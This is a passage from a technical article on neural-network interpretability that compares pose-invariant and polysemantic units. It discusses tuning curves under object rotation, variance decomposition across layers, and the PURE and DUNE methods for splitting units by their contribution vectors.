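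Kurtosis measures how few tokens a unit promotes, but not whether they have anything in common. Suppose a unit has a similarity of 1 with ten tokens out of 50,000 and 0 with the rest. Its excess kurtosis is about 5,000, whether the ten tokens are all names of dogs or five are names of dogs and five are names of cars.

A more direct test checks whether a unit picks out labelled examples of the concept. It can show that two units with the same apparent meaning differ greatly in how selective they are. Dravid and colleagues compared a Rosetta unit and a non-Rosetta unit from the same language model, both of whose top examples seemed to be about JavaScript. They used each unit to select JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Rosetta unit scored 0.98 and the other scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. The non-Rosetta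 unit also responded to PHP and similar code.

### One word with several senses

In language models, a unit that detects a single word can look polysemantic if that word has several meanings. For example, if a unit only detects the word "bank", grouping its top-activating examples by meaning would produce two unrelated concepts, loans and rivers.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures how common this is. It compares which units are active for pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither, using 407 words with at least two senses. In all nine language models tested, sentences with the same word and different meanings activated more similar sets of units than sentences with different words and the same meaning. The paper expresses the effect as a ratio:

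R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

Each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. R is above zero if a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so a shared word still matters more in the last layer, but by less.

The paper also identifies units in GPT-2 that respond reliably to a particular word. Of these, 67.3% responded about equally to both senses of the word, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. Among units rated polysemantic by a standard score, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word.

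That 57% applies only to inputs chosen for their ambiguous words, so it doesn't measure how much of all reported polysemanticity is spurious. After a correction for word detectors, most of the flagged units still counted as polysemantic, and between 6.5% and 10.4% no longer did. The paper describes that range as a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

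Images have no words in this sense, but a contour or texture could play the same role. CLIP would probably put cat faces and car fronts in different clusters even if 4e:55 responded only to a shape they share. The clusters would then reflect how CLIP groups the images rather than what the unit responds to.

### Choices that change the score

The choice of embedding model strongly affects these scores. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated D for 200 units with a different text encoder, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.21. For the Machine Interpretability Score, replacing DreamSim with LPIPS, an older similarity measure, lowered the correlation with human results from 0.80 to about 0.50. The monosemanticity score for directions found by sparse autoencoders also depends on an image encoder.

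The number of examples matters almost as much. When units were ranked by the Polysemanticity Index, the ranking from 40 patches correlated at 0.42 with the ranking from 50, although the two sets share 40 patches. With ten patches, the correlation was about 0.21. GPT-5.4 judged fewer units monosemantic as Dravid and colleagues showed it more images, since any additional image might not fit the pattern. The share judged monosemantic began to stabilise at around 20 images. The gap between Rosetta and other units stayed about the same throughout, so comparisons between groups of units may be more reliable than the percentages.

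The number of clusters often depends on a setting rather than on the unit. The Polysemanticity Index can only find two to five clusters. With Foote's method, the number depends on the distance threshold, which determines how broad a concept may be. For example, one unit in GPT-2 had six clusters, but two of them were about numbers of events, and a higher threshold could merge those two.

Finally, the clusters depend on the dataset, just as the top examples do. The dog-head unit might have one cluster in a dataset where most of the dogs face the camera, but three in a dataset with many profiles.

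## Measuring a unit's response as an object turns

If a dataset contains few dogs in profile, its photographs can't show how the dog-head unit responds to profiles. Experimenters can avoid this problem by turning an object through a series of known angles and recording the unit's activation at each one. The plot of activation against angle is the unit's tuning curve, and it tests pose invariance more directly than top examples do.

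### Setting up the experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Make an image of the object at each of a series of evenly spaced angles, either by rendering a three-dimensional model or by photographing a real object. Keep the lighting, the background and the distance to the camera the same.
2. Run the network on each image and record the unit's activation.
3. Plot the activation against the angle.
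4. Repeat this with other individuals of the same kind, with other kinds of objects, and on other backgrounds.

For a channel, the experimenter also has to choose which copies of the unit to record. A snout moves across the picture as the head turns, so a different copy may come to respond most strongly. Recording the highest activation at any position keeps this shift from being mistaken for an effect of pose.

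Rendering gives full control over the angles. For example, Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, rendered 1,261 chairs, 485 cars and three other kinds of objects from 36 angles, 10 degrees apart. Real objects take more work, but several collections of photographs and videos already exist. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, compare their own collection with fourteen others, including the first three in this table:

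| Dataset | Categories | Objects per category | Views per object | How the objects turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORB | 5 | 10 | 648 | On a turntable |
| RGB-D | 51 | 3–14 | 750 | On a turntable |
| iLab-20M | 15 | 25–160 | 88 | On a turntable |
| Toybox | 12 | 30 | about 4,200 | In a person's hand |

An object on a turntable never shows its underside. The Toybox videos include views from below, but a hand always covers part of the object.

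### Four tuning curves

Suppose an experimenter renders a dog at eight angles, 45 degrees apart, starting from the front. The two profiles are at 90 and 270 degrees, and the back is at 180 degrees. In this invented example, four units respond as follows:

| Unit | Response to the dog at 0°, 45°, …, 315° | Mean ÷ maximum | Mean response to other objects | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 8, 7, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.77 |
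| B | 9, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 1, 6, 9, 6, 1, 6, 9, 6 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.69 |

Dividing the mean response by the maximum gives a simple measure of tolerance. It is 1 for a flat curve and 1/8 for a unit that responds at only one of the eight angles. Selectivity compares the mean response to dogs with the mean response to other objects:

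selectivity = (preferred − other) / (preferred + other)

For unit A, this is (7.75 − 1)/(7.75 + 1) = 0.77.

Unit A is a good candidate for a pose-tolerant dog detector, and unit B responds mainly to dogs that face the camera. Unit C has perfect tolerance, but it also responds at 8 to everything else, so its tolerance is not evidence that it detects dogs.

Unit D's curve has two separate peaks, one at each profile, and the unit hardly responds to the front or the back. It resembles the mirror-symmetric neurons in the macaque's AL face patch more than it resembles A or B, although its tolerance of 0.61 suggests a unit halfway between those two. The tolerance score doesn't show the two peaks because it uses an average, which doesn't depend on the order of the responses. A unit that responded 6, 9, 9, 6, 6, 1, 1, 6 would also score 0.61, but with a single broad peak on one side of the dog.

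### Four types of response to a turning mug

One way to keep this information is to measure how many times the response rises and falls in a full turn. Wang and colleagues did this with a video of a mug that turned around twice in about 20 seconds. They ran Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, on the frames and recorded all 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into regular waves. For n evenly spaced angles θⱼ, the size of the wave with k cycles per turn is

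aₖ = (2/n) |Σⱼ f(θⱼ) e^(−ikθⱼ)|

For unit B, a₁ is 4.0 and a₂ is 1.8, so its response varies mainly once per turn. For unit D, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 4.0. Both values are small for unit A (1.2 and 0.5) and zero for unit C. The two numbers also distinguish D from the unit with one broad peak, which has the same mean and maximum but an a₁ of 3.7 and an a₂ of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues looked at two cycles per turn, because a mug's handle sticks out to the side twice in each turn. They found four types of units:

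- units that are active when the handle is visible
- units that are active when the handle is in front of or behind the mug's body
- units that are active throughout the video
- units that are never active.

The first two types have curves like D's, but one type peaks where the other has its troughs. Units of the third type tolerate this turn, but a video of a single mug can't show whether they detect mugs, because they might respond to the hand holding it or the wall behind it.

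### Scores based on firing and on range

Goodfellow and colleagues' invariance score is the local firing rate L divided by the global rate G. It reduces the tuning curve to whether the unit fires at each angle, so with a threshold of 4 it doesn't distinguish a response of 6 from a response of 9. At that threshold, if all eight views of the dog count as transformed inputs, L is 1 for unit A, 0.75 for D and 0.375 for B.

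In the two-layer convolutional network, the score for rotation in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. This was the largest relative gain of the four tests, ahead of translation, which rose from 15.2 to 23.0. If G was at its target of 1%, a score of 19.3 means a unit still fired on about 19% of the transformed inputs.

These inputs were film frames at most a twelfth of a second away from the original. A camera that circled an object in ten seconds would move only 3 degrees in that time. The score therefore measures tolerance to small turns and provides little evidence of tolerance to larger ones, such as the turn from a frontal view to a profile.

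Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, used larger turns. For each unit, they made a grid of average activations with one row per category and one column per viewpoint, and scaled the values to lie between 0 and 1. A unit's preferred category is the row with the highest average. If aⱼ is the activation for this category from viewpoint j, â is the average of these values and ā is the average over all other categories, then

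selectivity: S = (â − ā)/(â + ā)

invariance: I = 1 − (maxⱼ aⱼ − minⱼ aⱼ)

specialisation: Γ = √(S·I)

We can apply this to the four invented units by dividing each unit's responses by its maximum:

| Unit | S | I | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Since Γ multiplies the two scores, C's perfect invariance no longer helps it. The range also separates D from A more clearly than the mean does, but the range depends only on the highest and lowest responses. A unit that responds at 9 from seven angles and at 0 from the eighth has an invariance of 0, even though its mean response is 88% of its maximum.

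Madan and colleagues used these scores to study networks that had to name both an object's category and its viewpoint. One of their datasets has 15,000 rendered images of five car models, divided into five ranges of viewing angle. They withheld some combinations of model and angle from training and used them to test the networks. When they trained on more combinations, without adding images, the networks did better on the withheld ones, and the median specialisation of units in the last convolutional layer rose. This fits the idea that specialised units help a network handle new combinations. But Madan and colleagues changed the training data rather than the units, so something else may have improved the accuracy. The angles in this dataset cover only a quarter turn, so a unit with high invariance may still not respond to the back of a car.

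In the networks that learned both tasks together, about half of these units were more selective for viewpoint than for category. Such a unit might respond to the front of any object. Its curve for dogs could look like B's, so an experimenter needs the individual curves for other objects, not just their average, to know what the unit detects.

Averaging over other objects can also hide a second meaning. Suppose a unit responds at 8 to both cats and cars from every angle, and at 0 to eight other categories. Its mean response to the nine categories other than cats is 8/9, or 0.89, so its selectivity for cats is (8 − 0.89)/(8 + 0.89) = 0.80. This polysemantic unit has perfect invariance and a higher selectivity than unit A. Replacing the average with the highest response to any other category would reduce its selectivity to zero, but only if the test includes cars.

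### Separating viewpoint from the object

The scores so far describe one preferred category. Aubry and Russell instead asked how much of the variation in a layer comes from viewpoint and how much from differences between objects of the same category, which they call style. For an object s seen from viewpoint v, they split the activation, after subtracting the overall average, into three parts:

F(v, s) = V(v) + Y(s) + Δ(v, s)

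V(v) is the average over all objects seen from that viewpoint, Y(s) is the average over all viewpoints of that object, and Δ is what remains. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

var(F) = var(V) + var(Y) + var(Δ)

Dividing each variance on the right by var(F) gives the share due to viewpoint, style and the remainder. This table gives the shares for two networks trained on ImageNet, in the last pooling layer (pool5) and the two hidden layers after it:

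| Network | Part | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| AlexNet | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| AlexNet | Remainder | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| VGG | Viewpoint | 21.2% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| VGG | Style | 26.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| VGG | Remainder | 52.4% | 39.3% | 31.5% |

Viewpoint accounts for less of the variation in later layers, as we would expect if units become more tolerant of viewpoint changes. But the table's viewpoint figures average separate experiments on turning an object, shifting it and changing its size, so they don't isolate the effect of turning.

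The remainder also matters, because it contains any effect of viewpoint that differs between objects. Suppose a unit's response to one chair is 9 from the front and 1 from the side, and its response to another chair is 1 from the front and 9 from the side. The average response is 5 for each viewpoint and for each chair. The viewpoint share is therefore zero, although turning either chair changes the response by a factor of nine. A small viewpoint share is good evidence of tolerance only if the remainder is also small, and in AlexNet the remainder was still 35% in fc7.

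Aubry and Russell also tried to recover a chair's orientation from its photograph by finding the rendered view with the most similar activations. The estimate was within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs when they used pool5, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. These results support the same conclusion without relying on the three-way split.

### How much view information a layer keeps

As an object makes a full turn, its images trace a closed loop in a layer's activation space. The layer could separate objects by shrinking each loop to a point, which would make an object's views indistinguishable, or by moving the loops apart at full size, which would preserve viewpoint. In *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015) tested which of these AlexNet does, using images of household objects rotated on a turntable and photographed from three heights.

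They compared how similar nearby views of an object are in a layer (the table K) with how similar they would be if the loop were a perfect circle (the table K°):

alignment = ⟨K, K°⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K°‖)

⟨K, K°⟩ is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries. The alignment is 1 if the two tables are the same up to a constant factor. Alignment was highest in pool5 and fell in later layers. Bakry and colleagues suggest that pool5 does better than earlier layers because it tolerates shifts, which would otherwise distort the loop.

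They also tested how well simple methods could recover an object's category and pose. A linear classifier identified the category best from fc6, with about 90% accuracy. Pose was easier to recover from the convolutional layers, but a regression still recovered it from fc6 and fc7 with about 63% accuracy, even though AlexNet had never received any pose labels. The loops shrank substantially only in the output layer. So through most of its layers, AlexNet separates objects while keeping information about their pose.

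This limits what we can infer about individual units. A few units with curves like B's or D's are enough to make pose readable from a layer, even if every other unit in it is pose-invariant. Conversely, one pose-invariant unit doesn't mean the layer has lost the pose.

Newer models also keep information about viewpoint. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) studied eight of them, including the image encoders DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The main test scenes contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around them, it turned and zoomed to keep the centres of both spheres at the same pixels. Ding trained a linear readout to estimate the viewing direction from each model's activations, and its average error on new scenes was below 7 degrees for every model.

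This alone doesn't show that the models represent direction, because the spheres' apparent sizes and shadows also change as the camera moves. A small network given only measurements of those sizes and shadows had an average error of 3.6 degrees. To distinguish between the two explanations, Ding moved the camera to positions outside the range the readouts had learned from. The small network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the readouts of seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 9 degrees. The activations of those seven models therefore contain more than a few simple measurements of the picture.

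### Other reasons for a flat or peaked curve

Turning an object changes other things in the image besides its pose, commonly its apparent size, and any of these changes can affect the tuning curve. A car covers more of the picture from the side than from the front, so a unit that responds more to larger objects could have two peaks, like unit D. Scaling the views to the same size would remove this difference, but it would also enlarge the details of the frontal view. The experimenter can instead show the frontal view at several sizes and check whether size alone changes the response enough to explain the peaks.

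A unit's curve can be flat because the unit detects a texture rather than the object. A dog's head has fur on every side, so a fur detector could have a curve like unit A's. It also wouldn't respond to teapots or chairs, so it would pass a selectivity test that used only smooth objects. Rendering a fur-covered teapot, or a dog's head without fur, would show whether the unit responds to fur or to the head.

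A fixed background can raise a unit's response at every angle, but it can't produce differences between angles. In Aubry and Russell's experiments, background colour accounted for 14% of the variation in AlexNet's fc7 layer and 35% in a network with the same design trained to recognise scenes. An experimenter can check for the background's effect by showing it without the object and by measuring the curve on several backgrounds.

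Some objects look the same from many sides, so a flat curve for them is not evidence of tolerance. A plain ball on a turntable produces nearly identical images at every angle, so any unit will respond to it evenly. Bakry and colleagues left out 17 of their 51 categories for this reason. Wang and colleagues found weaker oscillations for a cup than for a mug, because a cup has no handle. Plotting the curves of a few units from the first layers shows how much the image changes. If these curves are also flat, the object is unsuitable for the test.

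Renderings may also affect a network differently from photographs. Aubry and Russell repeated their analysis on photographs of 80 real objects from 41 viewpoints each. The share due to rotation again fell in later layers of AlexNet, but only from 35.4% in pool5 to 29.5% in fc7. Ding found a larger difference between spheres and scanned household objects. With the household objects, the models no longer encoded direction in a form shared by all scenes. Even readouts fitted to a single pair of objects failed outside the range of camera positions used to fit them.

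Finally, a curve only describes a unit's response at the angles measured. Unit A's response could fall to zero at 20 degrees without changing any of the eight measurements. Measuring every 10 degrees would make such a gap much harder to miss, but turning an object around a vertical axis still doesn't show it from above or below. A readout of viewpoint can fail for the same reason. Ding's readouts for cylinders were accurate at familiar camera positions but failed at new ones, possibly because the visible part of a cylinder's top changes with the height of the camera, and every new position combined a direction with an unfamiliar height.

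### Tolerant units and accurate models

A network can misname an object even when a unit that detects it has a flat response curve. Suppose the dog-head unit stays at 8 when a dog turns its back, but a sheep unit rises to 10 because only woolly fur is visible. If the network picks the class with the stronger evidence, it reports a sheep. The error comes from the sheep unit, not from a lack of pose tolerance in the dog-head unit.

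Networks can also recognise objects in orientations where their units respond less evenly. Those that Cooper and colleagues trained did so with airplanes, and the mug experiment provides further evidence. Wang and colleagues set units in the last hidden layer to zero, starting with those whose responses oscillated most as the mug turned, and tested the network on 100 photographs of mugs. The evidence for "mug" fell much faster than when they zeroed units at random, so the units most sensitive to the mug's pose were also among the most useful for recognising mugs. Zeroing roughly the top 20 slightly raised the network's confidence in "cup", which fits with most of these units responding to the handle.

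A model's accuracy on turned objects therefore has to be measured separately. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, rendered cars, ships, motorcycles and animals while controlling their size, position and rotation. Rotation in depth, by up to 90 degrees in either direction, was the hardest change both for two convolutional networks of the time and for people who saw each picture for at most 25 milliseconds. Changes in size were the next hardest, followed by rotation in the picture plane and then position.

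*Strike (with) a pose*, a 2019 paper by Alcorn and colleagues, claims that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. Madan and colleagues cite it as evidence that convolutional networks struggle with unusual views. One likely reason is the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs mostly show objects from a few conventional angles. They also found that, when training on images of toys, adding views improved accuracy less than adding toys. With 12 toys per category, increasing the number of images per toy from one to 40 reduced the error on ImageNet photographs from 33.0% to 24.8%. With the total number of images fixed, increasing the number of toys per category from one to 30 reduced it from 60.6% to 21.4%. But the test photographs were mostly conventional views too, so extra views might help more with unusual poses.

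Recent results show that models still perform worse when the viewpoint changes, though on related tasks rather than on naming objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether models could mark out the same objects in views from new angles. DINOv3, DINOv2, DINO and CLIP were the most robust, while SigLIP2 and TIPS became much worse at extreme angles. Tolerance also varied by object. DINOv3 was generally the strongest model, but it was among the weakest for coat racks and guitar stands at extreme angles.

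*Every9D-22M* (2026) tested whether models can estimate an object's orientation. On its broad collection of everyday objects, the best existing model came within 30 degrees of the correct orientation less than half the time. The viewpoints in an older dataset, ImageNet3D, are concentrated around the horizontal, so a model can do well on it by assuming that objects are in a conventional pose. A model that ignored pose completely could still name every object correctly, so a low score for estimating orientation doesn't mean that a model fails to recognise objects.

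## Telling many views of one thing from several unrelated things

The dog-head unit's top examples can form two groups, left profiles and right profiles. Feature visualisation with a diversity term may produce an image of each, and the weights show two pathways into the unit. Unit 4e:55 could give the same three results, with cats and cars in place of the two profiles.

Clustering scores have the same problem. If an image embedding encodes pose, as CLIP's did for Gupta and Kumar's dog-face channel, two profile views of one object can get the same silhouette score as two unrelated objects.

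The methods PURE and DUNE split a polysemantic unit by grouping images according to how they activate it instead of how they look. Both use contribution vectors, which list how much each unit of the previous layer adds to the unit's activation. Foote calls these vectors neuron embeddings.

### Identical contributions, different meanings

Suppose a unit receives input from a cat-face unit, a car-front unit and a unit for pairs of round spots, such as eyes or headlights:

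| | Cat face | Car front | Round spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contributions for a cat | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributions for a car | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Both photographs activate the unit at 5, but in different ways. The cosine similarity of their vectors is 1/17, or about 0.06, so a clustering algorithm would separate them.

If we rename the three columns "head facing left", "head facing right" and "fur", the same numbers describe a dog-head unit and its responses to the two profiles. An algorithm that receives only the contribution vectors must treat both units alike, since its input is identical. Better settings can't fix this, because the vectors don't encode that left and right heads belong to one kind of object.

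### Clustering the contributions: PURE

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each pure feature has its own circuit, and that a polysemantic unit is one that several circuits share. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each image, multiply the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the gradient of the studied unit's activation with respect to it. While the studied unit is active, this gradient is simply the weight, so the result is the contribution vector.
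3. Divide the 100 vectors into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one.
4. Treat each centre as a "virtual" unit. To find out which virtual unit a new image activates, calculate its contribution vector and look for the nearest centre.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE, which doesn't change the network, to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. They then cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were within and between clusters. PURE separated the images better than clustering by the layer's activations, and almost as well as clustering the crops with the image encoder DINOv2.

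The advantage over activations makes sense because a layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one unit in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images can have very different activations because some contain airplanes and others boats, which have little to do with this unit. Contribution vectors give little weight to such differences.

In ResNet-50, splitting a unit's top examples into two groups made each group clearly more uniform for a few hundred of the 2,048 units. One unit's images separated into lipsticks and boars, and another's into printed letters and orcas. But k-means returns two clusters for any unit if k is 2, so finding two clusters is not evidence of two concepts. The evidence has to come from how far apart the clusters are. Dreyer and colleagues measured this distance with CLIP, which can also separate different views of one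 thing.

### Splitting the weights: DUNE

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, go further and replace the unit with several subunits that add up to it:

1. Collect the image positions that activate the unit most strongly. For a DINOv2 network, they used 400,000 positions, roughly a sixth of those they had sampled from ImageNet.
2. Calculate the contribution vector at each position and scale it to length 1, so that only the mix of contributions matters.
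3. Cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups, chooses their number itself and leaves ambiguous points out. By default, a group needs at least 1,000 members.
4. Average the vectors in each cluster, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to it.
5. Divide the unit's weights among the subunits, one per cluster. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one cluster, that subunit gets the whole weight. If it contributes clearly more to a few of the clusters, their subunits share the weight equally. Otherwise all subunits share it.
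6. Add up the subunits' outputs to get back the original unit.

In the cat-and-car example, step 5 gives these weights:

| | Cat face | Car front | Round spots | Response to the cat | Response to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Subunit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Subunit 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The two subunits add up to the original in every column. This works for any list h of incoming activations, because the subunits' weights w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴷ⁾ sum to the original weights w, and so

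w⁽¹⁾·h + … + w⁽ᴷ⁾·h = w·h

The unit's constant is split in the same proportions as its weights, and any ReLU is applied after the subunits are added together, so the network computes exactly what it did before. This is not evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts, because a random split of the weights would also add up to the original unit.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with a random division on the last layer of DINOv2. Their coherence score measures how similar the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly are in the network's representation. For their prediction score, they choose one concept for each unit and measure how well it predicts the unit's activation on new images. Both scores are percentages.

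| Units | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The contribution vectors therefore contain real structure, and the improvement isn't just from having more units. Results on ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, were less convincing. Coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but prediction rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. InceptionV1 is also convolutional, so it's uncertain how well DUNE would work on it.

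### Do different routes mean different concepts?

Bağcı and colleagues assume that if two distinct concepts activate a unit, they should do so through different circuits. To read the clusters as concepts, we need the converse, that different circuits imply different concepts. If the dog-head unit is as pure as Olah and colleagues believe, it is a counterexample to the converse, because left and right profiles reach it through different units.

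PURE and DUNE could therefore split this unit into a left-facing and a right-facing part. This is an inference from the wiring, as neither method has a published test in which an object turns. The split is less likely if much of the response comes from inputs that both profiles share. If the contributions were (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 4), with fur as the last entry, their cosine similarity would be 0.8 instead of 0.06. The direct pathways from parts of heads to the later head detectors could raise the similarity in this way.

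A split by direction also requires the previous layer to have separate channels for the two directions. If its only snout channel ignored direction, the two profiles would activate the same channel at different positions, so contribution vectors with one entry per channel would be nearly the same for both.

The published examples are mixed. Dreyer and colleagues used PURE to split a unit that responds to white spots into two parts, one for white spots on dark round objects and one for white spots on bird wings. PURE seems to have divided one pattern by its surroundings. In contrast, the top images for one of DUNE's subunits show dogs that a vision-language model described as being "in various poses and environments". That subunit is not limited to a single view, although other subunits of the same unit may also respond to dogs.

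The number of clusters is not a reliable count of concepts either. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units, but Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum cluster size or the number of positions to make DUNE produce about as many units as the methods they compared it with. Their adjustments therefore determined the average number of subunits per unit, which was about 4, 8 or 16.

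Splitting by pose would not lower most of the evaluation scores. Left-facing dogs resemble each other more than dogs in general do, so the split would probably raise the coherence score and the CLIP separation. The prediction score might fall, since "dog" is a poor predictor of a subunit that responds only to left-facing dogs. But the prediction score rose from 28.6 to 36.2 as the average number of subunits went from 4 to 16, which is mild evidence that the additional splits were not mainly by pose.

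Contribution vectors can also fail to distinguish concepts if the earlier units are polysemantic. Suppose, as in the earlier toy example, that a car adds 0.5 to each of four dog units, and that a unit in the next layer adds them up. A car's contributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The average over one dog of each breed is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which points in the same direction. Dogs and cars would look like a single concept because the dog units already respond to both.

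In some cases, finding that images activate a unit through a shared route may reveal more than comparing the images. One ResNet-50 unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills, but CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in separate clusters. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate inputs that look different or inputs that the model treats differently. The second aim is ambiguous for a pose-invariant unit, because the model treats views of the same object differently in one layer and alike in the next.

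### Using class labels to avoid splits by pose

An earlier method avoids most splits by pose because it compares classes rather than individual images. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) look for channels that contribute to the network's evidence for at least two classes. Such a channel may detect several concepts, or one concept that the classes share, as with breeds of dog. To tell these cases apart, they average the contribution vectors of all the training images in each class, and count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of two averages is below 0.5.

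Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, whose averages have a similarity of 0.47. After the channel is split in two, one new channel responds to the clocks and hardly at all to the cauliflowers, and the other does the reverse. Across all the split channels, the matching new channel responded at 114% or 125% of the original activation on average, and the other at −9% or −21%.

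Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes with a similarity below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet. This supports the link between different routes and different concepts, but only for whole classes. A shape that two unrelated objects share would not show up in WordNet.

The averaging protects against splits by pose. If beagles and huskies both face left in half of their photographs, the left and right pathways contribute equally to both averages. This protection fails if the photographs of one class mostly show a different pose from those of the other. The averaging would also hide two unrelated causes within one class, such as the cat faces and cat legs that activate 4e:55.

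### Turning the object and exchanging it

Experiments can supply the information that the contribution vectors lack. The most direct experiment is to render a dog's head in left profile, turn it to the right in steps of a few degrees, and record the activation and contribution vector at each step. If the activation stays high while the contributions move gradually from one cluster to the other, the clusters are views of one object and the unit tolerates the turn between them. If the activation drops halfway through the turn, the clusters are still views of one object, but the unit does not tolerate every pose between them.

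A polysemantic unit can't pass this test, because no rotation turns, say, a cat into a car. Failing the test is weaker evidence of polysemanticity, because related objects, such as a football and a golf ball, can also activate a unit by different routes without being views of each other.

It is therefore useful to vary the object and the pose separately. Photographs often don't allow this. If most of the cats in a dataset face the camera and most of the cars stand at an angle, the same two clusters could reflect either the object or the pose. With renderings, an experimenter can show every object in every pose and note the cluster that each image falls into. An invented unit might give this result:

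| Object | Left profile | Front | Right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | Cluster 1 | No cluster | Cluster 2 |
| Husky | Cluster 1 | No cluster | Cluster 2 |
| Hatchback | Cluster 3 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 3 |
| Sports car | Cluster 3 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 3 |

Changing the pose of the same dog moves its image from cluster 1 to cluster 2, but changing the breed while keeping the pose leaves the image in the same cluster. Clusters 1 and 2 therefore show dogs in different poses. Cluster 3 shows a different kind of object, so the unit responds to two kinds of object across the three clusters.

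In DUNE, a researcher can easily merge clusters 1 and 2 by adding the weights of their two subunits. This gives a single dog subunit, and the subunits still sum exactly to the original unit. A researcher can therefore let DUNE split a unit too finely, then merge the subunits that turn out to respond to views of the same thing.

### New objects and near misses

When no rotation connects two clusters, they may still have a common description, which has to predict more than the examples it came from.

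To test a description, someone writes it down and then collects objects that fit it but don't resemble either cluster. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 1% of random photographs, and the test uses 20 new objects. Three or more would activate the unit by chance in only about one in a thousand tests. So if three do, the description is related to what activates the unit, but it isn't the right description, because the other 17 objects also fit it and failed. If nearly all 20 activate the unit, the case for a single concept is strong.

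Near misses test whether a unit responds only when the proposed concept is present. These images keep most of the details of a good example but lack the concept. For a proposed dog-head unit, they could include a dog's head with its parts in the wrong places or a teapot covered in fur. If the unit still responds to them, it detects something simpler than a dog's head.

Near misses can also help compare the clusters. If removing the snout stops the response to both profiles, the two clusters depend on the same part. If one response depends on whiskers and the other on a radiator grille, the unit looks more like a union of separate cases. This comparison is less informative when two views show different parts of an object, because each response can depend only on the parts in view.

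### What later units do with the response

The dog-head unit has the same outgoing weights for both profiles, just as 4e:55 has the same outgoing weights for cats and cars. An experimenter therefore can't compare weights between inputs, but can check which later units are active for each input.

To test how the network uses a unit, an experimenter can select the later units that receive its largest positive weights and show the network images from each cluster. The experimenter then sets the original unit to zero and records which later activations fall. If the same dog and breed units fall for both profiles of a dog, the network uses the two views alike. If cat units fall for one cluster and car units for the other, later layers are using other evidence to separate cats from cars again.

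Neither result is conclusive. A later unit that detects a dog's head to the left of its neck has to distinguish left-facing dogs from right-facing ones, although both are dogs. Later units could also use cats and cars in the same way, for example as evidence that an image doesn't show a landscape.

With DUNE, an experimenter can run a finer version of this test by switching off one subunit and leaving the others on. Bağcı and colleagues tried something similar in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They suppressed the subunits that supported a chosen object, such as a cake, and checked whether the object disappeared from the description. In one setting, it disappeared from 54% of descriptions, and 67% of the other objects remained. When they edited the original units strongly enough to remove the chosen object from 55% of descriptions, only 41% of the other objects remained.

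So the subunits can be more specific than the original units, but the experiment doesn't show whether some of them respond to only one view of an object. It suppressed all the strongest subunits for an object together, and these could have included one for left-facing dogs and another for right-facing dogs. Suppressing them one at a time, on images of dogs facing each way, would show whether any are specific to one view.

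### Four hard cases

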